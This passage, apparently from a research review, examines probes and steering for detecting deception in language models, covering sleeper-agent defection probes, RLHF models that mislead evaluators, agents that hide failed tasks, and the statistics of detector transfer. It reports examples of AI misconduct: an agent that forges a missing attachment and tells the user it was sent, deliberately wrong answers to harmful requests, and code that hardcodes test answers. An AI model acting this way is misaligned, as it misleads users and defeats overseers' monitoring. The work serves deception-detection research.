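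Deception that nobody instructed may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. One can tell these cases apart by changing what the audience believes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously skeptical owner is probably acting from habit. Smith and colleagues suspect that sleeper agents' deception is closer to this kind of habit than to acting on beliefs about an audience.

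The model may also be role-playing. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also narrated its own posture and calm expression, as if writing fiction. When asked who would most likely write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider trading scenario in the 2025 probe study raises the same doubt, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot.

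A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it admit that it wasn't. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. Gemini may therefore have been sincere when it gave the wrong name under the first prompt. If so, a probe that scored the answer as honest would have been right.

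Sometimes a model knows that its answer is false but doesn't try to hide it. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, the model was told that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and was asked to answer with a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose.

Researchers can look for evidence of intent in a model's written reasoning. But this misses every lie that the model doesn't spell out there, and a probe that works on the remaining lies may only detect words about deceiving. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents, whose actions can contradict what they tell the user. An agent's deception may still be a reflex rather than intentional, but it can do harm either way, so they consider it a useful target.

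Smith and colleagues argue that without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, nobody can test whether a detector works on it. This is a version of the assurance claim, not a prediction that detectors will fail. Causal experiments wouldn't solve the problem, because judging whether steering turned "deceptive" answers into "honest" ones relies on the same doubtful labels. They also point out that a feature active in every lie could be a cause of lying or a "side product", and would help a detector in either case.

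In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for statements the model believes are false. To establish belief, they kept only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added an answer key as a hint, which sometimes made the model switch answers. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, one of their probes separated the switched answers from the others almost perfectly, and so did the model's leaning toward yes or no when asked about the answer. However, a model that trusts the key may have come to believe its new answer.

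In their test on politically sensitive topics, the researchers had an AI judge rate each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and kept only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. The high AUROCs therefore don't show how the probes would handle half-truths like the one about the shipments.

### A negative result from 2024

An early attempt to detect unintended deception with a sleeper-agent probe failed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards answers people approve of. The training barely improved accuracy, but it made wrong answers more convincing. For example, human evaluators accepted 47.9% of incorrect programs after the training, up from 29.6% before it.

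Wen and colleagues then tested whether a version of Anthropic's defection probe could detect the errors. They started from the same two texts about being a helpful AI, but trained a small neural network instead of a linear probe and tried various layers and training settings. The method worked well on a sleeper agent, but even the best version did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

The two tests differ in more than the origin of the deception. Anthropic's probe scored a prompt before the model answered, while Wen and colleagues scored the finished answer. More importantly, their positive examples were wrong answers, whether or not the model knew they were wrong. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, so it could learn to write faulty programs without representing them as faulty. If it believed its programs were correct, even a perfect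 lie detector would have scored no better than chance.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found a more basic problem in the question-answering experiments. The questions were about long stories, which the training setup cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never received the story. A model answering without the relevant part of the story usually can't know whether its answer is right, so there is no hidden knowledge for a probe to find.

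After Chandna and colleagues corrected one of these experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't re-examine the programming experiment, and Wen and colleagues describe their probe test mainly in terms of programs. The critique therefore doesn't overturn the probe result, but that result mostly shows that a probe for planted defection doesn't detect mistakes, and it is weak evidence about lies.

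### Agents that hide a failed task

A probe could predict a sleeper agent's defection from the last token of the prompt. That position may contain little information about uninstructed deception, since Luikham (*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, 2026) got an AUROC of only 0.604 there with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Li, Guo and colleagues (*Before Agent Tells The Lie*, 2026) instead used the activations that build up while an agent works.

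Their agent, Qwen3-14B, received tasks that it couldn't complete as requested, with no instruction or added incentive to deceive. The tasks came in five types:

- a tool is broken
- a file is irrelevant or lacks the necessary information
- a local decoy file could pass for the real source
- a longer workflow lacks a download tool
- a longer workflow depends on a file that doesn't exist

The agent could report the problem or hide it, for example by guessing an answer or making up a file. For each run, Li and colleagues identified the first step that showed which the agent would do, and gave the detector only the steps before that one. They trained the detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, and half of the runs in each set were deceptive.

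The detector uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two runs, rather than a linear probe. At each layer, the detector averages the activations over the tokens in each step and then over the steps. The result for one run is G. A neural network compresses G to 300 numbers, and the kernel k(G, G′) equals 1 for identical runs and approaches 0 for very different ones.

During training, the network learns to separate the honest runs from the deceptive ones as groups. The measure of separation is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two groups P and Q,

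MMD²(P, Q) = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

This quantity is large when runs resemble others in their own group more than they resemble runs in the other group. The training objective divides it by an estimate of its noise, so a reliable separation counts for more than an erratic one.

To score a new run, the detector calculates its discrepancy from the honest training runs and subtracts its discrepancy from the deceptive ones. Most of the terms are the same for every run, which leaves

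score(G) = 2 × [average k(G, deceptive) − average k(G, honest)] + constant

If k were an ordinary dot product, this would be the difference-of-means probe, up to a constant. The learned kernel can draw curved boundaries that a linear probe can't, but the detector still learns only from labeled examples, so it is just as correlational.

### How early the forecast works

The detector had an AUROC of 89.4% when given every step before the revealing one. A new detector that Li and colleagues trained without the last seven of these steps reached 90.4%.

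The two figures come from different sets of runs, so they don't show that a forecast is just as good seven steps earlier. Only runs with at least eight steps before the revealing one have any left after seven are removed, and the longer runs come mainly from the two workflow types. Li and colleagues don't report how many runs remained.

Their other results suggest that the remaining runs were easier. They trained eight detectors, each on data with a different number of steps removed, and tested every detector on every version of the data. The average AUROC across detectors was 82.6% with no steps removed from the test runs and 90.0% with seven removed. Losing information shouldn't improve a forecast, so the change in runs is the most likely explanation.

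Removing the last seven steps may also leak the label through the length of what remains, which depends on when the revealing step came. If deceptive runs tend to go on longer before that step, the detector could learn to recognize how much history was averaged. A live monitor's input couldn't be prepared this way because nobody would know in advance when the revealing step would come.

In a second experiment, closer to live monitoring, Li and colleagues applied the same eight detectors, without retraining, to the first step of each run, then to the first two, and so on. Average AUROC rose from 51.2% after one step to 80.0% after ten, but after eleven, most detectors were close to chance.

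The sudden drop probably reflects which runs were long enough to include, or how few there were, because one more step in an average of eleven is unlikely to erase so much information. The selection of longer runs could also explain part of the rise. Tracking the same long runs from the beginning would show how much the signal itself grows.

The training and test runs also share the same five task types, so the detector is tested on new examples but not on held-out scenarios. It could therefore use the task type as a shortcut. For example, if there were two equally common task types, and 80% of the runs on one and 20% on the other were deceptive, a detector that recognized only the task type would have an AUROC of 0.80.

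Li and colleagues did add a training term that discourages the network from separating task types within the honest or deceptive group. The near-chance result after one step is also evidence against the network relying on task type, since the task is in the prompt from the beginning. Still, training on four task types and testing on the fifth would be a much stronger check.

They report no comparison with a text-only detector, so it is unclear whether the activations gave any earlier warning than the transcript would have. After several steps, a transcript contains failed tool calls, repeated attempts and the agent's own comments, any of which might show where the run is heading.

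### Steering the flagged agents

Li and colleagues also intervened on the running agent, which few studies of deception detectors do. At each layer, they subtracted the average deceptive activation from the average honest one within each task type, then averaged the differences across task types. When the detector flagged a run, they added double each layer's vector to that layer's activations as the agent continued.

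| What the flagged run would have been | Became or stayed honest | Became or stayed deceptive | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 121 | 88 | 7 | 216 |
| Honest | 35 | 13 | 0 | 48 |

Steering made 56.0% of the flagged deceptive runs honest, and the honest share of all 500 runs rose from 50.0% to 71.6%.

The detector caught 216 of the 250 deceptive runs (86.4%) but also flagged 48 of the 250 honest ones (19.2%). At those rates, if one run in 20 were deceptive instead of half, only about 19% of the runs it flagged would be deceptive.

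Steering toward honesty also made 13 of the 48 flagged honest runs (27%) deceptive. Some of the changes, whether to honesty or to deception, may therefore have come from disturbing the agent, regardless of the steering direction used. Li and colleagues report no test with random directions, which could have measured this. Still, the gap between 56% and 27% suggests that their direction had an effect of its own.

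The direction may have made the agent quicker to give up rather than more honest. Every task had an obstacle, so an honest run always ended with the agent reporting a problem, and an agent that gave up more quickly would have shown the same improvement. Such a direction could also make the agent report failure on tasks it was able to finish.

The experiment also doesn't validate the detector. The detector computes a nonlinear function of activations averaged over earlier steps, while the steering moves the current token's activation along a straight line. The detector and the steering direction come from the same labeled runs, but the agent could be sensitive to that direction without using whatever the detector measures.

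### Reading one model's lies with another model

*AgentDecept* looks for cases where an agent's report contradicts what it did, which is the kind of evidence Smith and colleagues want from agents. Its agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task adds some pressure, such as a notice from an authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches.

In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem.

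An AI judge compares each report with a record of what happened. It treats information as known to the agent only from the turn after the agent received it, so a false statement made before an error appeared doesn't count as concealing that error. This makes the labels more reliable, but they identify misleading behavior without establishing whether the agent intended to mislead. By this standard, the share of runs with deception ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

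The benchmark's linear probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 but detected only 21 of the 37 deceptive runs (56.8%) at a 2% false positive rate, and 7 at 1%. A combined detector that also covered omissions and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943 and detected 35.9% at a 2% false positive rate.

The false positive rates are per turn, and a run lasts 16 turns on average, so the rate per run could be much higher. The AUROC puts a limit on it. Suppose a threshold catches a share c of the deceptive runs and flags a share f of the honest ones. Every flagged honest run then scores higher than every deceptive run that the probe missed, so

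AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − c)

The probe catches 21 of the 37 deceptive runs (c = 0.568) and misses the other 16. Given its AUROC of 0.979, its false-positive rate f can be no more than about 5%, assuming that the AUROC compares whole runs, as the number of examples suggests. Its false alarms must then be concentrated in relatively few runs.

The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash rather than those of the Gemini agents, so it could detect any intention the agents had only through the text. GLM could represent a mismatch in that text, such as one between a tool's error message and a later claim that the tool had worked. The probe is therefore a kind of text monitor that uses GLM's activations to interpret a transcript. It suits explicit false claims because the transcript already contains the evidence against them.

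A detector can therefore work without detecting a cause of the behavior, but this one scored the misleading report itself, after the deception had happened. To test whether it can predict deception, researchers would have to run it only on the part of the transcript before the report.

The same approach could provide a useful control for Li and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could feed Qwen's unfinished runs to a different model and train the same kind of detector on that model's activations. If this detector's forecasts were just as good, the warning signs would probably be in the visible transcript, such as a pattern of failed tool calls. If Qwen's own activations gave clearly better forecasts, they would probably contain information about Qwen's later behavior that the other model couldn't recover from the text.

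## What happens when researchers alter the directions that probes read

Li and colleagues didn't steer with the measure their detector used, but other researchers have altered a probe's own direction, or the features that contribute to it, and compared the effect on the model with the probe's accuracy. They have found some excellent detectors that have little influence on behavior, and some directions that barely detect a behavior but can change it a great deal.

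### Why detection and steering can differ

As with the sleeper agents, how well a probe with direction w (of length 1) separates two groups depends on the difference δ between their average activations and the spread s of the scores within each group:

d = (w·δ) / s

Now let M be the model's leaning toward one answer over another, such as its score for "True" minus its score for "False". Let g be the gradient of M, which points in the direction where a small change to the activation raises M fastest. Steering by a small amount α along w changes M by about

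ΔM ≈ α(w·g)

Detection therefore depends on how activations differ between examples (δ), while steering depends on how later layers respond to a change (g). Training does not force δ and g to point the same way.

Ablation depends on the activation as well as the gradient. Removing the part of an activation h that lies along w changes M by about

ΔM ≈ −(w·h)(w·g)

so it has little effect if h hardly extends along w, or if later layers ignore that direction. These approximations hold only for small changes.

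A probe can give weight to a coordinate that is unrelated to the behavior. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is x₁ = B + N, where B indicates the behavior and N is unrelated variation, such as the topic, and another is x₂ = N. The score x₁ − x₂ equals B, so it predicts the behavior perfectly. The weights on x₁ and x₂ are equal in size, but x₂ only cancels N. A researcher who altered x₂ might see no change in the behavior, even though the probe's accuracy depends on x₂.

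### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used an existing method to build a truth probe at layer 20, on the last token of the prompt. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

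To see what the probe relied on, they used an SAE with 16,384 features, which approximates each activation as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active that feature is in the current example. Putting this sum into the probe's score gives

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + f₃(w·d₃) + …

A feature's contribution to the score is therefore its activity times its alignment with the probe.

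Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features once by alignment alone (the size of w·dᵢ) and once by gradient (how much a small change in fᵢ would shift the model between "True" and "False"). The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small part of either list. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

The researchers then subtracted selected features from the activations while the model ran. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model always gave a valid answer, so the flips didn't come from breaking its output.

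A further comparison, with 16 features in each set, shows where the mismatch comes from:

| What the researchers removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
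| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

To choose the first set, the researchers trained a filter that used both alignment and activity. Only 3 of the 16 features in this set were also in the set they chose by alignment alone. Removing the first set flipped almost as many answers as removing the entire probe direction, which flipped 18.1%.

The ablation formula helps explain these results, because removing a feature changes the answer only if the feature is active and later layers respond to it. Alignment measures neither condition, and the gradient measures only the response. The features that produced the probe's score affected the model's answer about as much as the whole direction did. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to interpret a probe by its largest weights, but it doesn't show that this probe reads something irrelevant.

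The intervention also didn't make the model honest. In a test with 800 statements, it flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The imbalance is partly because the model originally answered "True" 710 times, but 12% of its "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of its "False" answers. The features seem to push the model toward saying "True" whether or not that is the honest answer.

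The gap between shared and probe-only features also shrank when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The main results come from one model and one layer.

Another probe detects code that cheats by hardcoding the answers to visible tests. Only 26% of its score survived when the researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's approximation. Removing the SAE features most aligned with it barely affected the original probe, because most of what it read was missing from the SAE's features. Ablating SAE features can therefore have little effect because the SAE failed to capture the signal.

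The researchers tested which parts of a probe's direction influence the answer a model is about to give. They used the same kinds of statements throughout, so none of these experiments tested whether the probe predicts well in new situations.

### Steering along a deception probe

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) steers with a deception probe's own direction. It studies models that respond to harmful requests with instructions that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong. These answers fooled all the tested programs that judge harmfulness from the text, so the researchers trained instruction-pair probes to detect them.

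It is hard to check whether a fake bomb recipe is deliberately wrong, so the researchers validated the probes on school math problems. Each problem had a harmless version and a version about a harmful subject such as smuggling. They kept the problems that a model solved in the harmless version, then gave it the harmful version with a system prompt telling it to protect against misuse by answering dishonestly. Because the model had solved the harmless version, a wrong answer was probably deliberate. QwQ-32B got 85 problems right and 85 wrong, and the probe separated the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

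The researchers next added the probe's direction to the residual stream at every token. Pushing one way raised the share of wrong answers to 96%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 5%. The increase alone would be weak evidence, since a strong push in almost any direction might ruin a model's arithmetic. The decrease is much better evidence, because random damage wouldn't make the model solve problems it had been getting wrong. But the push that lowered the share might have weakened the model's response to the system prompt rather than its tendency to deceive.

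In a second test, the model could refuse a harmful request, comply, or give a fake answer, and it wasn't ordered to deceive. Steering one way along the direction reduced its choice of fake answers by 22%, and steering the opposite way increased it by 27%. The effect was smaller than in the first test, which suggests that the direction influences this choice without determining it.

To test the probe on unprompted deception, the researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B on about 900 correct solutions to ordinary problems and 100 deliberately wrong solutions to harmful ones. The original reasoning often cited the system prompt as the source of the deception, so they had Claude rewrite it to make the decision to deceive look like the model's own. The fine-tuned model sometimes treated the harmful problems as ordinary math and answered correctly. The probe separated its honest and deceptive answers with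 an AUROC of 0.97.

This looks like transfer to a new cause of deception, but the test was fairly easy. The probe's score is an average over the reasoning as well as the answer, and the reasoning openly stated the plan to deceive. On the original QwQ-32B, GPT-5 detected deception just as well by reading the text. The researchers also used the test problems to choose the best layer, which was 38 in the original model and 48 in the fine-tuned one, but they had tested steering only at layer 38.

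The same fine-tuning on another model, Qwen3-32B, caused false alarms. This model sometimes planned a wrong answer in its reasoning but then gave the correct one, and the probe still signaled deception. The probe may have correctly detected the plan, but a plan the model doesn't carry out is a poor predictor of its answer.

### Instructed and uninstructed deception in the same model

Luikham compared detection and steering across instructed and uninstructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt described a scenario and a fact, and then a user asked about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate, or to leave out relevant information. In the uninstructed version, it gave the model a reason to deceive. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would lead to a stop-work order and heavy fines.

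GPT-4.1 Mini labeled the uninstructed answers, and the rest were labeled according to their instructions. On a sample of 120 answers, a human rater agreed with GPT-4.1 Mini about fabrication 85% of the time and about omission 82% of the time.

The table gives results for probes at layer 35. "Response" means the probe used the answer's tokens, and "prompt" means it used the last token before the answer.

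| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed, response | Instructed, response | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Uninstructed, response | Uninstructed, response | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| Instructed, prompt | Uninstructed, response | 0.918 | 0.893 |
| Uninstructed, prompt | Uninstructed, prompt | 0.604 | 0.530 |

A probe trained on uninstructed deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception, while the best transfer in the other direction was weaker. A probe trained on uninstructed examples can't learn to detect an order to deceive, because those examples contain none. It must use some other feature, which instructed lies seem to share. Luikham similarly suggests that the judge's noisier labels may have made the probe less likely to rely on features specific to one setting.

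Transfer from instructed to uninstructed deception also depended heavily on the layer. In one run, balanced accuracy was 0.500 at layers 20 and 25, 0.638 at layer 30, and 0.873 at layer 35. Probes that Luikham trained and tested on instructed responses had perfect accuracy at all four layers, so those results could not be used to select layer 35.

Distinguishing between kinds of deception was even harder. A probe trained to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart in instructed responses recognized only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions in uninstructed ones.

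Luikham steered the model by adding or subtracting directions at layers 19 to 32 while it wrote. Each direction was a difference between mean activations, taken either from the last prompt token or from the response. The directions from the last prompt token worked best, even though probes could barely read uninstructed deception there.

On uninstructed prompts, answers had an average fabrication score of 6.2 out of 100. Adding the direction from instructed fabrication raised the score to 84.8, and adding the direction from uninstructed fabrication raised it to 45.9. With random directions of the same strength, it stayed between 3.9 and 7.3. Subtracting the uninstructed direction when prompts ordered the model to fabricate lowered the score from 91.0 to 37.8.

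Because the model rarely fabricated without an instruction, Luikham separately examined the cases where it did. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 96.6% of these answers honest, and subtracting the uninstructed direction turned 86.2% honest. These percentages match 28 and 25 cases out of 29, a difference of only three answers. Random directions turned an average of 35% honest. Since all these answers were fabrications, even a random change could only leave them dishonest or make them honest, but the two deception directions still had a much larger effect than random ones.

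Directions taken from the response, where deception was easiest to read, worked less well and did more damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Luikham measured this damage by perplexity, for which lower is better and which was 4.8 without steering. Subtracting the instructed fabrication direction raised perplexity to 7.3 when the direction came from the last prompt token and to 48.2 when it came from the response. In the worst case at this strength, subtracting the uninstructed omission direction taken from the response raised perplexity to 64.5 and did not reduce omission.

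A position with almost no readable signal can still supply a good steering direction. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed scores, an AUROC of 0.604 corresponds to a separation of about 0.37 standard deviations, which is nearly useless for judging a single prompt. Averaging over many prompts can still reveal the difference, and steering then amplifies it. The instructed direction may work for a simpler reason, which is that at the end of the prompt it probably contains a representation of the instruction itself. Adding it could therefore act much like telling the model to fabricate.

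The experiment shows that instructed and uninstructed deception respond to some of the same interventions in this model. At layer 35, the directions taken from the response for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. But Luikham didn't ablate the probes' own directions or steer with them, so the results don't show that the model uses what those probes read.

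### Equally accurate detectors with different effects

Comparing two good detectors of the same thing gives the clearest evidence that a detector's accuracy doesn't determine its influence on the model's behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 on, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

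The researchers built two directions that each separated the questions almost perfectly. One was the difference of means. For the other, they took the weights that convert the model's final activation into scores for possible next words, averaged those for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for confident openings such as "The".

The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.11. Adding the difference of means made the model fabricate more often, while adding the direction built from cautious openings reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%.

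A third direction, built from openings that express refusal, separated the questions with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The researchers consider it better for steering than the detectors, but their data support this only weakly. In a test on 20 invented things, the direction built from cautious openings raised refusals from 60% to 85%. The part of the refusal direction orthogonal to the cautious direction raised them to 80%, which is one fewer refusal.

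An SAE feature is a better example of detection without control. It was active on 88% of the questions about invented things and none of the ones about real things. Amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 didn't change how often the model refused.

However, these detectors identify the kind of question, not how the model will respond. "Perfect detection" here means recognizing that Norlandia is unfamiliar. A probe that predicted which of these questions the model would refuse could be much more closely connected to the model's behavior.

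In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested that kind of prediction. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B questions about science, history, culture and cinema, many of them about events after its knowledge cutoff, and compared 147 refusals with 402 wrong answers. Before the model had written anything, a linear probe on its last layer predicted with 89.4% accuracy whether it would refuse or answer wrongly. The best classifier that used only information about the question reached 82.0%, so the activations added information beyond the question's wording.

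Kazei then fitted the same kind of probe just before the model's final rescaling step instead of just after it. The new probe had almost the same accuracy, 88.9%, but its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.49 to the first. The probes' accuracy did not show how differently the two directions would affect the model's answers. Pushing the activation along the original direction by nearly its own size made 92% of the wrong answers begin like refusals, while the same push along the new direction did so for only 41%.

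Even the stronger direction mostly controlled the opening words. In a test on 30 wrong answers, a push of this size made 97% begin like a refusal, typically with "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% became actual refusals. The rest gave an answer, usually a wrong one. Forcing the model to start with "As", without changing its activations, produced refusals 37% of the time.

Kazei also tried a probe that predicted whether an answer would be correct. Its accuracy was 82.4%, but steering with it had no consistent effect. The strongest push turned 17% of wrong answers into correct ones, and so did an equally strong push in the opposite direction. The probe may mostly have detected how hard the questions were, since a classifier that used only the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty reached 80.0%. The result is therefore not clear evidence that a probe can detect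 correctness without controlling it.

### The four combinations

A direction can thus be good or bad at detecting a behavior, and good or bad at changing it. There is at least one example of each combination:

| | Steers well | Steers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Detects well | The direction for formatting JSON in Gemma 2 2B | The SAE feature for invented things in the same model |
| Detects poorly | The direction for uninstructed deception at the last prompt token in Llama-3.1-70B | A typical random direction |

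In the JSON example, from Galeone and colleagues, the model was asked for data in JSON, a format that starts with a curly bracket, and always placed it inside a marked code block. The researchers subtracted the output weights for the code-block marker from those for the bracket. The resulting direction separated the two formats almost perfectly. Adding it to the activation, at only 0.6% of the activation's length, removed the code block from every answer. None of 100 random directions changed the format.

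The close match is to be expected because, near the end of the network, this direction's score is roughly the model's preference for one first token over another. A detector built this way reads the choice that the model is about to make, and steering changes that same choice. The refusal directions in Kazei's experiments work in much the same way. Detection and control match most closely when the detector predicts only one word ahead, but a safety monitor needs to predict much further.

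The deception probe's direction in QwQ-32B also worked well for detecting deception and for steering the model, and the effect of steering lasted through a whole chain of reasoning to the final answer. It is the best example here of a deception detector that reads a direction the model uses.

Random directions don't always belong in the last cell, since a lucky one could detect the sleeper agent's defections.

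### Why failed steering doesn't refute a detector

The signal a detector reads must be reliably correlated with the behavior, and a shared cause can make it so. A barometer helps forecast the weather even though moving its needle doesn't change the weather. The original defection probe may have worked the same way.

Steering can also fail because of how researchers carry it out. Jayabahu found no consistent effect from pushes of at most 8.6% of the activation's typical length along a probe that read a secret value perfectly. In Kazei's experiments with a different model, pushing along the probe direction changed few openings at 12% of the activation's length but nearly all at 91%. Jayabahu's model also never told rivals the truth before steering, so the test could only have detected an increase in honesty.

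Steering along a single direction may not be enough to change a model's behavior. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) examines probes that predict which of three kinds of behavior a model's written reasoning will show. Steering along a single probe direction changed none of the 726 cases of one kind, and random directions did no worse. Combining up to eight directions had a partial effect on another kind when the steering was strong. However, strong steering can also produce confused text, as it did in the *Among Us* experiment.

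Researchers can make a null result more informative by showing that their method would have detected an effect. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which studies empathy in model outputs, pairs each null result with such a check. It also tests removing and adding directions at every layer, in case changing one layer has too weak an effect. The empathy directions were easy to read but gave at most partial control, whereas earlier researchers had controlled sentiment with the same kind of intervention.

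If steering and ablation both fail to change a model's behavior in a careful experiment, the probe may still predict that behavior, but its predictions depend on a correlation that may not always hold. For example, Galeone and colleagues found that the signal for invented things, relative to random directions, was even stronger in Llama 3.2 1B than in Gemma 2 2B. Yet Gemma usually made up an answer, while Llama refused every time. If a monitor treated this signal as a warning of fabrication, it would usually be right about Gemma, but every warning it gave about Llama would be false.

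### Why successful steering doesn't guarantee transfer

Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction w on the prompts tested, so w·g isn't zero there. But a probe can detect deception in a new scenario only if deceptive and honest activations in that scenario differ along w by enough to stand out from the other variation. If δ′ and s′ are the difference and spread in the new scenario, the probe's performance depends on (w·δ′)/s′, and steering doesn't measure δ′ or s′.

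Within one model, Luikham found that instructed deception supplied the best direction for causing fabrication on uninstructed prompts, but probes trained on it transferred less well than those trained on uninstructed deception. Choosing training data by how well it steers would therefore have produced the weaker detector.

Steering with the defection probe that Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt worked best on the two sentiment backdoors that the probe was worst at detecting.

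Steering a model along a direction can also produce a behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. For example, forcing answers to start with "As" makes some of them end in refusal, but a detector for that word would miss any refusal that starts differently. Similarly, a direction that can make a model lie may be absent from most of the lies it tells without steering.

Ablation is more relevant to missed detections. If a model could never deceive without a certain feature, a probe that measured the feature accurately would detect every deception, though it might still raise false alarms. None of these experiments comes close to showing that a model needs such a feature to deceive. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole direction of a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98, 82% of the model's answers stayed the same.

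## Whether causally identified features forecast behavior better

A direction that changes a model's behavior may still be a poor way to detect that behavior, so steering and ablation alone can't show that causal evidence improves forecasts. There is a theoretical argument that causally validated measures forecast better in new situations, and some researchers have tested this by making the same forecasts with causally validated measures and with measures that lack that validation.

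### The invariance argument

When the wording or subject of a prompt changes but the task doesn't, many correlations inside the model may also change. If later layers use a feature to produce the output, and they still work the same way, that feature should remain correlated with the output. A probe that reads something else relies on a correlation that may no longer hold.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, made this idea precise for statistical prediction. They consider a target Y, a set of predictors X, and data from several environments, which differ because someone or something has altered some of the variables. If S contains all the direct causes of Y, then

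P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment

as long as nothing interferes with Y itself and no hidden variable influences it. In a linear model, this means

Y = μ + γ·X_S + ε

with the same coefficients γ and the same distribution of the noise ε everywhere, however much the distribution of X changes.

Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in these experiments than in ordinary data. Once they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause. It may not be the real cause, because non-causal predictors can be invariant too, especially when the environments hardly differ.

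A probe rarely meets these conditions. It reads one direction, while many parts of the activations may influence the output, and the guarantee can fail if S omits some direct causes. It can also fail for indirect causes, which affect Y only through other variables. This is a problem for forecasting because the direct causes of a model's next word are its final-layer activations, which occur almost immediately before the word. Anything a monitor reads several steps before the behavior is at best an indirect cause. The guarantee also requires that later layers respond to the feature in the same way in the new situation, but a different system prompt might change their response.

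### By-products that predict just as well

The main objection to the comparative claim is that a by-product of a stable cause can predict behavior as well as the cause does. Suppose a feature c makes a model mislead its user, so that c is 1 before a deceptive answer and 0 before an honest one. The same feature also produces a by-product, perhaps a reassuring tone, which plays no part in whether the model misleads anyone. Researchers can measure both, but only with some noise:

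measured cause = c + noise (standard deviation 0.5)

measured by-product = s·c + noise (standard deviation 0.4)

The number s describes the link between the cause and the by-product and equals 1 in the training data. If the two noise terms are normal and independent, the formula AUROC = Φ(d/√2) gives the results below. The last probe combines both measurements, using the weights that best separate the training examples.

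| Probe reads | Link intact (s = 1) | Link gone (s = 0) | Link reversed (s = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The by-product | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.31 |

While deceptive answers are more reassuring than honest ones, reassurance (the by-product) predicts deception better than the cause does, because researchers can measure it more precisely. Using both improves the prediction slightly. If honest answers become just as reassuring, reassurance is useless as a predictor. If they become more reassuring, it ranks honest answers as more likely to be deceptive than the deceptive ones.

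The training data can't show whether the link will hold in a new situation, because it holds in every training example. Knowing which measurement is the cause protects against errors when the link breaks, but choosing that measurement makes forecasts slightly less accurate when the link holds. Whether causal features forecast better in practice therefore depends on how often new situations break such links.

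### Locating what the model uses

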